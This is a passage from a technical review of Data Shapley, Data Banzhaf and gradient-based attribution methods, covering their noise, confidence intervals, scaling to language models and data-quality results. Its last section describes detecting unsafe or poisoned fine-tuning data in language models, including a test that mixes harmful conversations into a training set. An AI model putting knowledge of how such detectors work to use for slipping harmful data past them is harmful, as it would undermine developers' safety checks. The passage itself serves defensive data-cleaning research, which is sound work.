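Wang and Jia found that changing only the random seed used in training can leave almost no agreement between Data Shapley rankings. They took 2,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, flipped 10% of the labels, and used 50,000 sampled subsets for each valuation method. They trained five neural networks on each subset, differing only in the random seed, to get five sets of values. The average rank correlation between the sets was 0.001 for leave-one-out, 0.038 for Data Shapley and 0.856 for the Banzhaf value. With leave-one-out and Data Shapley, fewer than 10% of the lowest-ranked images stayed in that group in all five sets, even when the group was half of the data.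 With random rankings, about 6% of the lower half would stay there.

These figures show that a Data Shapley ranking can be almost pure noise, not that it must be. For 2,000 images, 50,000 subsets amount to only about 25 complete orders. If the images together add 0.4 to accuracy, their average value is 0.0002. With a σ of 0.01, training randomness alone gives a standard error of almost 0.003 after 25 orders, about 14 times the average value. With so few orders, a correlation near zero is to be expected.

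All five Banzhaf sets used the same subsets, so they had the same sampling error and agreed more than sets based on independently drawn subsets would. Their correlation of 0.856 shows that changing the training seeds had little effect on the ranking, but it does not measure how close the ranking is to the true one.

### When the average hides the variation

Randomness also makes it less clear what a harmful example is. *f-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) compares two examples. Removing one always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points. Removing the other raises it by one point, but only in one training run out of ten. The average effect is the same, so a score based on averages ranks them equally. A developer who trains once would prefer to remove the example with the certain effect, while one who trains many models and keeps the best would gain more by removing the other.

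Panda and colleagues instead ask how easily one could tell from the results whether an example was in the training set. Their score, μ, is the distance, in standard deviations, between two bell curves, one for training with the example and one for training without it. A score near zero means that ordinary training randomness would hide the example's effect.

Estimating this directly would take hundreds of training runs, so they take measurements at many points within a single run. At each point, they compare the gradient for the test question with the average gradient of a random batch that includes the example, and then with that of a batch that does not. A gradient is the direction in which training would change the model. They calculate μ, which is an attribution score and not a Data Shapley value, from the differences between these two sets of measurements.

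They tested it on the language model Llama-3.1-8B after adding 50 biased instructions about Joe Biden and 50 about abortion to its fine-tuning data. For Biden, the most influential fifth of the data contained more than 60% of the biased instructions, compared with 44% for LESS, a method that averages similar gradient comparisons. Across three training runs, the scores also varied 64% less relative to their average.

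One biased instruction asked for a story about Biden's childhood. LESS scored it near zero because its average gradient similarity was unremarkable, but f-INE ranked it in the top 10% because the similarity was very high at a few points in training. But accounting for such variation made almost no difference to finding mislabeled handwritten digits, where f-INE was only 0.05% better than TracIn, another method based on average gradient similarity.

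### Data Banzhaf

Wang and Jia base their case for Data Banzhaf, which ranks examples by their Banzhaf values, on what they call a safety margin. This is the smallest change to the utilities that could reverse the order of some pair of examples in which one contributes at least τ more than the other, on average, at every subset size. They measure the size of a change as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all 2ⁿ utilities.

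They prove that the Banzhaf value has the largest safety margin of any semivalue, 2^(n/2−1) × τ. The table gives the margins from their formulas as multiples of τ:

| Training examples | Leave-one-out | Shapley | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 5.8 | 16 |
| 20 | 1 | 13 | 512 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 706 | about 10¹⁵⁰ |

The proof depends on how a semivalue weights subsets. Data Shapley gives the largest subset and the empty set a weight of 1/n each, so changing a few utilities can reverse a ranking. With the Banzhaf value, no small group of subsets has much influence.

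The enormous figure for 1,000 examples overstates the practical advantage, because ordinary noise affects all 2ⁿ utilities and so its total size also grows exponentially. Per utility, the Banzhaf guarantee covers changes with a typical size below τ/2, which is still useful. The definition also requires a gap at every subset size, but Kwon and Zou found that the gap between clean and mislabelled examples nearly disappears in large subsets. So τ may be close to zero for many of the pairs that matter.

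The theorem also covers the worst possible noise, which someone could choose deliberately. Random noise does much less damage. Suppose an analyst computed Data Shapley values for 1,000 examples from the utility of every subset, and each utility had an independent random error with standard deviation σ. The error in each value would have a standard deviation of only about 0.002σ. With a σ of 0.01, that is 0.00002, or 5% of the average value of 0.0004. The leave-one-out score would have an error of 0.014, or 35 times the average value. Training randomness is therefore a fundamental problem for leave-one-out, but its effect on Data Shapley depends mainly on how many utilities the analyst can compute.

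### The estimator for Data Banzhaf

The Banzhaf value has a practical advantage here, because one simple procedure uses every training run for every example:

1. Build a random subset by including each example with probability one half.
2. Train a model on the subset and measure its utility.
3. Repeat this for m subsets.
4. For each example, subtract the average utility of the subsets without it from the average utility of the subsets with it.

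The three-example case from earlier has eight subsets. The four that contain the mislabelled example C average 0.625 accuracy, and the other four average 0.7. The difference, −0.075, is C's exact Banzhaf value. Wang and Jia prove that no way of choosing random subsets makes this difference equal the Shapley value or any semivalue other than Banzhaf.

The number of training runs needed to bring the largest error below a fixed limit grows only as the logarithm of n. If the utilities of random half-size subsets have a standard deviation of 0.01, the standard error after m runs is 2 × 0.01/√m, which is 0.0001 for 40,000 runs. If the credits in permutation sampling had the same standard deviation, that method would need 10 million runs to reach the same standard error with 1,000 examples.

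But the values may also be smaller. Almost all the weight falls on subsets containing about half the training set, where one more example often makes little difference. If adding 100 examples to such a subset would raise accuracy by only 0.005, each example adds 0.00005 on average, and a standard error of 0.0001 is still too large to rank them reliably.

### Results with flipped labels

Wang and Jia tested several semivalues on 13 classification datasets, flipping 10% of the labels and training neural networks. They used 100,000 samples to estimate the values and flagged the lowest-valued 10% of examples. Random flags would give an F1 score of 0.1. These are averages of their published scores:

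| Datasets | Banzhaf | Shapley | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three image datasets, 2,000 examples each | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Ten smaller datasets | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.11 |
| All 13 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.12 |

Wang and Jia conclude that Data Banzhaf performed best overall. It beat Data Shapley on eight of the 13 datasets and tied on one. But Data Shapley had the higher average because it did much better on some of the other four, such as 0.65 against 0.47 on a set of fraudulent transactions and 0.57 against 0.36 on the Wind dataset.

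The number of orders may explain part of this pattern. For permutation sampling, 100,000 samples amount to 50 orders of 2,000 examples but 500 orders of 200. Data Banzhaf did better than Data Shapley where Data Shapley had few orders, but worse on average where it had more. The datasets also differed in other ways, including the type of network, so this is only a plausible explanation. Data Banzhaf seems most useful when the training set is fairly large, training is noisy and the compute budget is small. It is a poor choice if the harmful examples may have many copies, because copies shrink Banzhaf values much faster than Shapley values.

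### Confidence intervals

For a fixed training set, complete random orders give an approximate confidence interval without further work: the estimated value plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The interval accounts for randomness in the orders and, if every subset gets a fresh seed, in training. It works badly for a sharp backdoor until each poisoned example has received several negative credits, because an example with none so far would get an interval of zero width at zero.

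A different question is how an example's value would change if the rest of the training data changed. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification of Data Shapley via Statistical Inference*, treat the other examples as a random sample from a larger population. They use the theory of U-statistics, which are averages of some function over all subsets of a given size. Here the function is the marginal contribution of the example z:

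$$h(S)=U(S\cup\{z\})-U(S)$$

For each subset size, the average of h over all subsets of that size is a U-statistic. Data Shapley is the average of n of these, one for each size from 0 to n − 1. In the classical theory, the subset size stays fixed as the sample grows, but here the sizes grow with the training set, so Wu and colleagues use a newer theory for infinite-order U-statistics. They show that the usual sampling estimate becomes approximately normal as the training set grows, and they use its variance to calculate a confidence interval.

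Two methods can estimate the variance, Double Monte Carlo and Pick-and-Freeze. Pick-and-Freeze takes less computation, but Double Monte Carlo can be more accurate if it uses enough samples.

The appropriate interval depends on the decision. An analyst cleaning one particular training set needs to know how accurately the values describe that set. The interval from Wu and colleagues is more useful for predicting whether an example would still look harmful among other data from the same population.

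Jia and Pei (2026), in *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data*, consider whole suppliers, such as hospitals that each provide a new random batch of 500 patient records whenever someone asks for data. A supplier's value then varies from batch to batch, and estimating it from k random orders adds further variation. The two parts add up:

$$\text{observed variance}=\text{variance between batches}+\frac{\text{average variance between orders}}{k}$$

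Suppose a supplier's estimated values have a standard deviation of 0.003 across batches, and its credits within a batch have a standard deviation of 0.02 over 100 sampled orders. The sampling error in each batch's value then has a standard deviation of 0.02/√100 = 0.002. Subtracting its variance from the total variance leaves a standard deviation of about 0.0022 between batches. This estimate helps distinguish a supplier whose data is consistently harmful from one that happened to send a bad batch.

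### Convergence checks

Many analysts use a simpler rule and stop when the estimates stop changing, as Ghorbani and Zou do. But a running average changes slowly once it contains many orders, even if it is still inaccurate. Going from 10,000 orders to 10,100 typically changes an estimate by a tenth of its standard error. An analyst who sees changes of 5% might assume the values are accurate to 5%, when the typical error is closer to 50%.

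Comparing successive rankings has the same problem. Wang and Jia measure the rank correlation between the values before and after adding 1,000 samples, and call it the Relative Spearman Index. If an estimate already uses 50,000 samples, the old and new rankings share about 98% of their samples. If the estimate is a simple average, the correlation would be about 0.99 even if every example had the same true value and the ranking were pure noise.

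A better check is to calculate two rankings from separate sets of orders. If the two sets of values have a correlation of ρ, and their errors are independent and similar in size, the average of the two sets should have a correlation with the true values of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\rho}{1+\rho}}$$

If the two halves have a correlation of 0.5, their average has a correlation of about 0.82 with the true values. That drops to about 0.28 if the halves have a correlation of 0.04, which is close to what Wang and Jia found for Data Shapley. The check measures error from training randomness if each half uses its own seeds, and error from the finite validation set if each half also uses different validation examples. It doesn't detect error from truncation, which biases both halves in the same way.

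Sampling error doesn't account for the choice of utility either. *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* reports a correlation of −0.47 between the Data Shapley rankings for accuracy and F1 score on the Credit dataset. The standard error over five repeats is only 0.01, so sampling more orderings of the training data would not have settled which examples were bad.

### When a result is stable enough to act on

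The whole ranking rarely needs to be stable. If every estimate is within 0.0001 of the true value, any two examples whose true values differ by more than 0.0002 will be in the right order. Thousands of clean examples may be closer together than that, and their order will keep changing, but this does no harm unless the cutoff falls among them. An analyst can check this by comparing which examples fall below the cutoff in two independent halves of the sampling run. If each half flags the lowest 10% and the rankings are pure noise, the two halves will share about a tenth of their flagged examples.

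Before relying on a negative sign, the analyst should require a confidence interval entirely below zero and should also allow for the number of examples. If 1,000 examples have a true value of exactly zero, about 25 of them will have a 95% interval below zero by chance. Among a million such examples, about 25,000 will. Keeping the chance of even one such error among 1,000 examples below 5% requires an estimate about 3.9 standard errors below zero. In the earlier illustration, the mislabelled examples were four standard errors below zero after 10,000 orders, so only about half of them would pass this test, even though the ranking separated them almost perfectly from the clean ones.

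How stable a flag has to be depends on how it will be used. If a person will check every flagged label, a noisy ranking can save work as long as errors are clearly more common near the bottom. Automatic deletion calls for flags that recur when the analyst repeats the calculation with new orders, seeds and validation examples. Blaming a supplier calls for evidence from several batches and for someone to inspect the data.

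Retraining without the flagged examples is still the most direct test, but noise can make a single comparison misleading, just as it can a single marginal contribution. If accuracy varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.01, and removing the examples raises it by 0.005 on average, it takes about 32 runs with the examples and 32 without them for the improvement to be twice its standard error.

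## Can Data Shapley be computed for large language models?

The original form of Data Shapley requires too much retraining to be practical for language models, even small ones. In *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, Wang and colleagues took about four days to train GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, on one A100 graphics card. They used data from the Pile, a large public collection of text. A sample of 10 billion tokens (words or parts of words) makes almost 10 million training examples of 1,024 tokens each, so a single random order in permutation sampling would need almost 10 million trainings. At an average of two days each, these would take one card more than 50,000 years.

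Researchers have instead looked for values they can compute during a single training run, or for a substitute for training that takes less computation and gives similar values.

### Valuing one update at a time

Language models learn by a form of gradient descent in which each update uses a small batch of examples. In-Run Data Shapley, the method that Wang and colleagues proposed, treats every update as a separate game whose players are the examples in the batch. The utility of a subset is the fall in validation loss if only that subset had taken part in the update:

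$$U^{(t)}(S)=\ell(w_t,v)-\ell\Bigl(w_t-\eta_t\sum_{z\in S}\nabla\ell(w_t,z),\;v\Bigr)$$

Here w stands for the model's parameters before update t, ℓ(w, v) is the loss on a validation example v, and η is the learning rate, which sets the length of the step.

A batch of 16 examples has 65,536 subsets, too many to test at every update. But the step is so short that the validation loss changes almost in a straight line along it. With this first-order approximation, each example adds the same amount to the utility whichever other examples are present, and that amount is its Shapley value for the update. By linearity, its value for the whole run is the sum over the updates whose batch B included it:

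$$\phi_z\approx\sum_{t:\,z\in B_t}\eta_t\,\nabla\ell(w_t,v)\cdot\nabla\ell(w_t,z)$$

The dot product is positive if a step that helps the model predict the training example also helps it predict the validation example, and negative if that step makes its prediction of the validation example worse. The values of all the training examples add up to approximately the total fall in validation loss over the run.

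That amount is the same for every subset, so the example's first-order value for an update is also its Banzhaf value and its leave-one-out score. The properties that distinguish Data Shapley from these rules therefore don't affect the result.

The formula is identical to the idealised version of TracIn, a 2020 method that adds up gradient dot products over a training run. TracIn's inventors thought the idealised version was infeasible to compute, so they compared gradients at a few saved checkpoints and, in their implementation, only for the model's last layer. Wang and colleagues showed that the idealised score is a Shapley value for an approximate utility, and found a fast way to compute it at every update.

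### Similar examples in the same batch

The first-order version ignores any overlap between examples. A second-order version also allows for the curvature of the validation loss. Writing g for a gradient, the value of example z for one update becomes

$$\phi_z^{(t)}\approx\eta_t\,g_v\cdot g_z-\frac{\eta_t^2}{2}\,g_z^{\top}H\sum_{j\in B_t}g_j$$

where H, the Hessian, is a matrix that describes how the validation gradient changes as the parameters move. The extra term is large when the other examples in the batch push the model in the same direction as z and the loss curves strongly in that direction.

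Consider a model with a single parameter w, which starts at 0 and has a validation loss of (1 − w)²/2. One training example moves w up by 0.5. If the batch contains several copies of it, their steps add up:

| Copies in the batch | Fall in validation loss | First-order value of each | Second-order value of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.125 |

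With two copies, the first-order values add up to 1, twice the actual improvement of 0.5. The second-order values split that improvement equally between the copies. A third copy makes w overshoot its best value of 1, so the second-order values fall. They are exact here because the loss is quadratic.

In pretraining, where a model learns from a huge collection of text, this correction will rarely divide credit between copies, because they rarely land in the same batch. If 10 million examples are in random order and each batch holds 16, the chance that two particular copies share a batch is about 1.5 in a million. Even with 250 copies, usually no batch would contain two of them. When copies fall in different batches, the earlier one may get most of the credit or blame, because the model then has little left to learn from the later one.

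### Dot products without the gradients

The gradient for one example has as many entries as the model has parameters. Computing and storing a separate gradient for every example would slow training drastically, because graphics cards are fast only when they process a whole batch together.

Wang and colleagues avoid this with a technique they call the ghost dot-product. In a linear layer of a neural network, the gradient for one example is a product of two much shorter vectors, the layer's input a and the gradient b at its output. Training computes both anyway. The dot product of two such gradients is

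$$(a_1\otimes b_1)\cdot(a_2\otimes b_2)=(a_1\cdot a_2)\,(b_1\cdot b_2)$$

where ⊗ means multiplying every entry of one vector by every entry of the other. In a layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, the gradient has about 2.4 million entries, but the right-hand side needs only two dot products with a total of 3,840 multiplications.

Text is more complicated because every token has its own a and b. The calculation must compare each token of the training example with each token of the validation example, so the amount of computation grows with the square of the text's length. For long texts or narrow layers, forming the full gradients can take less computation.

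The algorithm adds the validation example to the training batch, so one backward pass provides everything needed for the dot products. It then reuses the stored quantities to update the parameters without the validation example, instead of making another pass. The second-order version needs one extra backward pass.

The table shows how many training examples per second Wang and colleagues could process with GPT-2 Small on one A100:

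| Training with | Examples per second |
|---|---|
| No valuation | 76.2 |
| First-order values, ghost dot-product | 70.5 |
| Second-order values, ghost technique | 34.4 |
| First-order values, separate gradients | 4.2 |
| Second-order values, separate gradients | 1.8 |

First-order values therefore add about 8% to the training time, and second-order values more than double it.

The approximations are accurate for the game they are meant to solve. Wang and colleagues compared them with estimates from random orders of the examples in a GPT-2 batch. The rank correlation was 0.99 at a learning rate of 0.0006, the highest they used in pretraining, and 0.79 at 0.005, an unusually high rate. Adding the second-order term did not noticeably improve the approximation of the utility. These results don't show how well the values agree with those from retraining.

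### Results on the Pile

In their main test, Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 for 20,000 updates on a random 10-billion-token sample of the Pile and valued each of the roughly 320,000 examples used. Around 16% had negative second-order values. After they removed these, a new model trained on the rest reached a test loss of 3.75 in about 25% fewer updates than the original. Removing data identified with influence functions, which approximate leave-one-out scores from the finished model, also sped up training, but by slightly less. Removing negatively valued data also helped Pythia-410M, a model with 410 million parameters.

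The removed text included pages of blank space, long lists of meaningless numbers and what looked like web-crawling errors. Other removed examples looked normal, and Wang and colleagues suspect that these differed from the validation text. The 16% is therefore not an estimate of how much of the Pile is faulty.

Another experiment tested how well the method traces the source of a text. GPT-4 wrote several versions of a passage from the training data, and each version served as the validation example. For a heavily paraphrased version, the original passage ranked about 32nd out of 320,000 on average. For a new text on a loosely related topic, the original ranked about 140th, while a search based on shared words ranked it around 21,000th.

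On mislabelled images, In-Run Data Shapley did better than retraining but was not especially accurate. This test used 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, with 10% of the labels wrong:

| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| KNN-Shapley | 0.760 |
| In-Run Data Shapley, second-order | 0.680 |
| In-Run Data Shapley, first-order | 0.678 |
| Influence functions | 0.654 |
| Data Shapley with retraining | 0.582 |

The estimates based on retraining used 1,000 trained models, enough for only about one complete random order of 1,000 images. Their low score mostly shows how well retraining works with little compute.

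### What the values mean now

Ordinary Data Shapley measures an example's average contribution to models trained on different subsets of the data. In-Run Data Shapley measures its contribution to one particular model, given that run's starting point and order of examples. Wang and colleagues recommend a score that does not depend on the random seed for judging data quality, and one that follows the training run for explaining why a particular model behaves as it does.

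The in-run values are computed with a formula instead of by sampling random orders, so they have no sampling error from those orders. Another training run might still give a different ranking.

The values also don't predict the effect of leaving an example out of the whole run. Each update's utility measures the effect of using a smaller batch for that update only, starting from parameters that the full training data produced. If an early example prepares the model to learn from later ones, the later examples get the credit for what they add. If an early example makes the model worse and later updates correct the damage, the example keeps its negative value even though the finished model may be no worse.

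An example's value also depends on when it appears in training. The values shrank towards zero as training went on, because the model had less left to learn. For a validation set of mathematical text, general web pages had positive values at first, then negative ones, and finally values near zero. A harmful document that appears late in training may therefore have a less negative value than a slightly unhelpful one that appears early. Comparing each example with others from the same stage of training would be a sensible precaution.

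The validation data must also be ready before training starts. If a problem appears later, an investigator can approximate the values from saved checkpoints, but it is unclear which checkpoints to use, and the choice can affect the results a lot.

### Adam and larger models

The original formula assumes plain gradient descent, in which an update is a sum of the examples' gradients. Most language models are instead trained with Adam or its variant AdamW. These optimizers keep running averages of past gradients and their squares, and use them to scale the step for each parameter separately. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 with AdamW but computed the values as if they had used plain gradient descent.

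*In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the training example's gradient in the dot product with the step that Adam would take for that example, given the averages from earlier updates. The ghost dot-product doesn't work with Adam's scaling, so the paper uses a linear approximation of the scaling to restore the fast calculation. With GPT-2 Small, speed fell only from 92.4 to 87.9 examples per second, and memory use hardly changed.

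Within a single Adam run, their values had a correlation of 0.999 with the actual effects of one-step updates, compared with 0.84 for the plain formula. The figure of 0.11 that their abstract gives for the plain formula appears to come from comparing separate runs with Adam and plain gradient descent. Ding and colleagues also estimated ordinary Data Shapley values by retraining with each algorithm, and found a correlation of only 0.06 between the two sets. This does not prove that the training algorithm changes the values so much, because Wang and Jia found a similarly low correlation when they changed only the random seed.

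The practical benefit of the Adam version is less certain than its accuracy. Ding and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The model was 88.8% accurate after they removed the lowest-valued 10% of its 5,000 training reviews, compared with 87.0% after they removed a random 10%. With 30% removed, the figures were 86.8% and 86.0%. These are averages over three training runs, but the test set had only 872 reviews, so differences this small could be partly due to chance.

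In a source-tracing test with about 1,000 texts, the Adam version ranked the original third or fourth on average when the validation text repeated part of it, while the plain version ranked it about 166th. In a similar earlier test by Wang and colleagues, also on a model trained with AdamW, the plain version ranked the original first out of 320,000. The gap in performance between the two versions probably depends a good deal on the setup.

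Other methods estimate how an example's influence carries through later updates. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including data value embeddings and a version of influence estimation for AdamW. The paper's software library includes both. For each layer, the library computes dot products from either the short vectors or the full gradients, whichever takes less computation.

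With this library, they compared gradients for models of up to 110 billion parameters on four graphics cards. Each run scored 512 training sequences, using either gradients from one fixed version of the model or influence functions. This suggests that the basic calculation behind In-Run Data Shapley can work at that scale. It doesn't show that anyone has applied the method throughout a complete training run of such a model, or that the resulting values would identify harmful data.

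### Replacing fine-tuning with kernel regression

Fine-tuning usually needs far less data than pretraining, so researchers can stay closer to the original definition of Data Shapley. *Helpful or Harmful Data?* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduced FreeShap, which still samples random orders of the training examples but replaces each round of fine-tuning with a simpler calculation.

FreeShap first measures how similar every pair of examples is, by comparing the gradients of the pretrained model's outputs. The result is a table called the empirical neural tangent kernel, K. The prediction of a model fine-tuned on subset S is then approximately

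$$f_S(x)=K(x,X_S)\,K(X_S,X_S)^{-1}\,Y_S$$

where X and Y are the inputs and labels in the subset. The table for a subset is just part of the table for the full training set, so FreeShap computes the gradients once and reuses them for every subset. The approximation works if fine-tuning changes the model only slightly, so that the pretrained gradients remain a good guide to what it learns.

The researchers compared FreeShap's values with those from actual fine-tuning on four text-classification tasks, using 500 training examples and BERT, an older language model. The rank correlations were between 0.53 and 0.73, versus 0.32 to 0.58 for Gradient Shapley. After they flipped 10% of the labels, FreeShap found the wrong ones significantly earlier than influence functions, TracIn and another method in seven of eight experiments, and did about as well in the eighth. It also found them earlier in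 tests with Llama 2, a much larger language model.

Another of their experiments suggests that the sign of a value is unreliable. They placed each of 50 examples in five different training sets for the same task and checked whether its FreeShap value kept the same sign. With 2,000 training examples, the sign changed at least once for 44% to 66% of the examples, depending on the task. Leave-one-out was worse, at 78% to 100%. If the signs were random, they would change at least once for about 94% of the examples.

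FreeShap works only for classification. Extending it to text generation would be difficult, partly because its kernel is a table with a row and a column for every combination of training example and possible output. With two classes, the table for 5,000 examples has 100 million entries. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the table for just 100 examples would have 25 trillion entries, even if the model predicted only one token per example.

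### Transferring values from a small model

Training a small model instead of the large one is simpler still. In *Data Selection for Fine-tuning Large Language Models Using Transferred Shapley Values*, Schoch, Mishra and Ji (2023) run every training example through the large model once and save the model's internal representation of it. They then compute Data Shapley values for a linear classifier trained on these representations, which amounts to fine-tuning only the large model's last layer. To save more time, they estimate the values on random parts of the training set and combine the results.

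The next step is to remove the lowest-valued examples a few at a time, retraining the linear classifier after each removal. The large model is then fine-tuned on the subset that gave the classifier its best accuracy on held-out data.

Schoch and colleagues tested this on RoBERTa-base (125 million parameters) and DistilBERT (66 million). Accuracy rose most on RTE, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. It went from 78.8% with all the data to 80.1% for RoBERTa, and from 61.8% to 65.2% for DistilBERT. Gains on the other two tasks were at most 0.7 percentage points.

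The values did not transfer well when the representations came from a different model. When the researchers chose RoBERTa's training data using DistilBERT's representations, its accuracy on RTE was 76.2%, lower than with the full dataset. Across both models and all three tasks, using the other model's representations gave a worse result than the full dataset in four of six cases. Schoch and colleagues conclude that low-valued data is probably a mixture of examples that harm any model, such as those with wrong labels, and examples that harm only certain models.

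A proxy that is even less like the large model needs more checking. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), which uses logistic regression on simple text features as its proxy, warns that values may not carry over to other architectures, model sizes or training procedures. Agreement between two scores computed with the same proxy is not evidence that the values carry over.

### Adding up separately trained models

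Developers often fine-tune a language model on preference data, which consists of pairs of answers with a label for the better one. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* assigns Shapley values to whole sources of such data. With ten sources, computing exact values would normally require training 1,023 models, one for each non-empty subset. Its method trains only ten, one for each source, and reconstructs the rest with language-model arithmetic.

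The arithmetic works on the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to an answer y to a prompt x. For each source in the subset, it adds the change that the source alone causes relative to the base model π₀:

$$\text{score}_S(x,y)=\log\pi_0(y\mid x)+\sum_{i\in S}\bigl[\log\pi_i(y\mid x)-\log\pi_0(y\mid x)\bigr]$$

Suppose the base model assigns two answers the same probability. Training on one source gives the first answer a lead of 1 in log-probability, and training on another gives the second answer a lead of 0.4. Training on both gives the first answer a lead of 0.6. The scores are enough to compare answers to the same prompt, so we can use them to calculate how often the model would assign the better answer a higher probability in a test set.

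The paper proves that this is exact for a family of training methods that includes DPO, a common way to train on preferences, under two main conditions. The developer must train on the sources one after another, using the model from each stage as the reference for the next, and each stage must reach its ideal solution. The order of the sources then makes no difference.

Training once on a mix of all the sources can produce a different model from training on them in sequence. If two sources are identical, for example, sequential training applies the same change twice, while the ideal solution for the mix is the same as for one source alone. Shapley values computed from sequential training therefore describe that procedure, even if the developer actually mixes the data.

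The experiments used several base models and real preference datasets to test whether training order mattered in practice and whether reconstructed scores matched those of models trained in sequence. The sources' values also varied with the reward model, a separate model that scores the answers. The method can indicate which source deserves a closer look, but it gives no values for the individual examples in that source.

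### Putting the example in the prompt

The newest approach does no training at all. Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, show the language model one example in its prompt and measure how this changes its prediction for a similar one:

1. Find the 15 examples whose prompts are most similar to that of a target example.
2. Record the log-probability that the model gives to the target's answer with no example in the prompt.
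3. Put one of the similar examples in the prompt and record the log-probability again. The change is that example's effect on the target.
4. Repeat for the other 14, and do the same for every target in the dataset.
5. Average each example's effects on all the targets it was paired with, and compare the result with those of its neighbours.

The method makes two approximations. It shows the model an example in the prompt instead of training on it, and it measures only what each example adds to an empty prompt, ignoring what it would add to a prompt that already contains other examples.

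Song and colleagues tested how ignoring larger subsets affects the scores. For 200 targets, they estimated full Shapley values by adding the similar examples to the prompt in random orders. These values had an average rank correlation of 0.66 with the single-example scores. Two halves of the full estimate correlated with each other at only 0.73, so the simpler scores did nearly as well as could be expected. They also took about one-nineteenth of the computation. But both sets of values measure the effect of examples in a prompt, so the comparison does not show whether that effect matches the effect of training.

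Scoring 160,800 preference pairs with a 9-billion-parameter model took 9.7 GPU-hours. The researchers estimated that TracIn with three checkpoints would take about 100 GPU-hours, and retraining-based Data Shapley at least 2,600.

They used the scores to look for bad ratings in HelpSteer2, a set of prompts with answers that people had rated for helpfulness. Among 8,433 answers with the top rating, they flagged 344 that made the model worse at predicting similar top-rated answers. They then looked for similar answers with low ratings and found 70 pairs to compare. Another language model confirmed a contradiction in 18 of the 70 pairs, compared with 4 of 70 random pairs from the unflagged answers. The confirmed cases included invented citations and wrong dates.

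To find reversed labels in preference pairs, Song and colleagues measured how an example's neighbours affected it, because the example's effect on its neighbours was not enough. They flagged unusually large effects in either direction. On a dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, the judge confirmed errors 2.2 times as often among the flagged pairs as among random ones.

Some evidence suggests that these errors also matter in training. Early in preference training, 57% of the confirmed contradictions pushed against the model's actual update, compared with 37% of clean examples. Retraining after correcting or removing the flagged examples raised the model's accuracy at choosing the preferred answer by 0.5% to 0.6% overall, and by 3.1% to 3.5% on test pairs whose reversed labels the researchers had corrected. The gains did not depend on the judge checking the flagged examples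 first.

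## Do attribution scores find unsafe training data in language models?

Most of the direct evidence comes from attribution scores that compare gradients, not from Data Shapley. No published study appears to have used Shapley values to look for deliberately poisoned examples in a language model's training data. The closest tests are the earlier ones in which Wang and colleagues used FreeShap to find wrong labels and Song and colleagues looked for bad ratings.

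The gradient results still provide some evidence about first-order In-Run Data Shapley, whose values are also dot products between gradients. But Wang and colleagues add these products up over every update of a training run, while the scores in this section mostly use compressed gradients from one or a few fixed versions of a model. The results provide little evidence about Data Shapley values computed by retraining.

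### Unsafe answers as the target

The analyst starts with a target set of prompts paired with unsafe answers, which can come from the model itself, users' reports or a public dataset. The analyst then computes the gradient of the model's loss on the target set and compares it with the gradient for each training example. If the two point the same way, training on the example makes the unsafe answers more likely. Suspicious examples therefore have high scores here, whereas they have low values when the utility is accuracy.

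A common version of the score for a training example z is

$$\text{score}(z)=\eta\,\cos\bigl(\nabla\ell(\text{target}),\,\nabla\ell(z)\bigr)$$

where ℓ is the loss and η is the average learning rate, which doesn't affect the ranking. The cosine depends only on the directions of the gradients, but a dot product also depends on their lengths. Suppose the target gradient is (1, 0), one training example has the gradient (0.1, 0) and another has (1, 3). The dot products are 0.1 and 1, so the second example ranks higher. The cosines are 1 and 0.32, so the first does. The cosine can be better at finding poison that the model has already learned well, because the gradients for such examples are small, as Hammoudeh and Lowd found.

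Scoring training data against a set of unsafe answers can find harmful examples that clean validation data misses, but the analyst has to know what kind of bad behaviour to look for.

### DABUF

Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, built a detector called DABUF on this score. They found that long unsafe answers make poor targets because most of the words are harmless, and their gradients outweigh those of the few harmful ones. For long answers, they therefore use known unsafe training examples as the target. To find these, they use a safety classifier, Llama Guard, to pick out fewer than 200 candidates from over 40,000 training examples, and people discard the false alarms. DABUF then looks for other examples with similar gradients.

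In the main test, Pan and colleagues mixed 97 harmful conversations from the ToxicChat dataset into 41,573 ordinary ones. They also added 127 conversations in which the model gave a safe answer to a harmful request, so that a detector could not succeed by flagging every harmful request. The harmful conversations made up 0.23% of the training set. A second test used 65 harmful answers from the XSTest-Response dataset.

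They compared DABUF with three tools that classify text by its content (OpenAI's moderation service, Llama Guard and WildGuard) and with GradSafe, which uses gradients but doesn't trace a model's behaviour back to its training data. The table gives the share of the top 100 flags that were right, and AUPRC, which is roughly the average share of flags that are right as the analyst works down the ranking until every harmful example has turned up. A random ranking would have an AUPRC of about 0.2%.

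| Method | ToxicChat, AUPRC | ToxicChat, top 100 | XSTest, AUPRC | XSTest, top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 11.7% | 16% | 11.8% | 19% |
| Llama Guard | 30.3% | 33% | 82.5% | 57% |
| WildGuard | 44.5% | 46% | 85.9% | 59% |
| GradSafe | 30.7% | 51% | 47.3% | 45% |
| DABUF with Llama-3-8B | 52.0% | 51% | 74.1% | 57% |
| DABUF with Gemma-2-9B | 49.1% | 52% | 64.1% | 53% |

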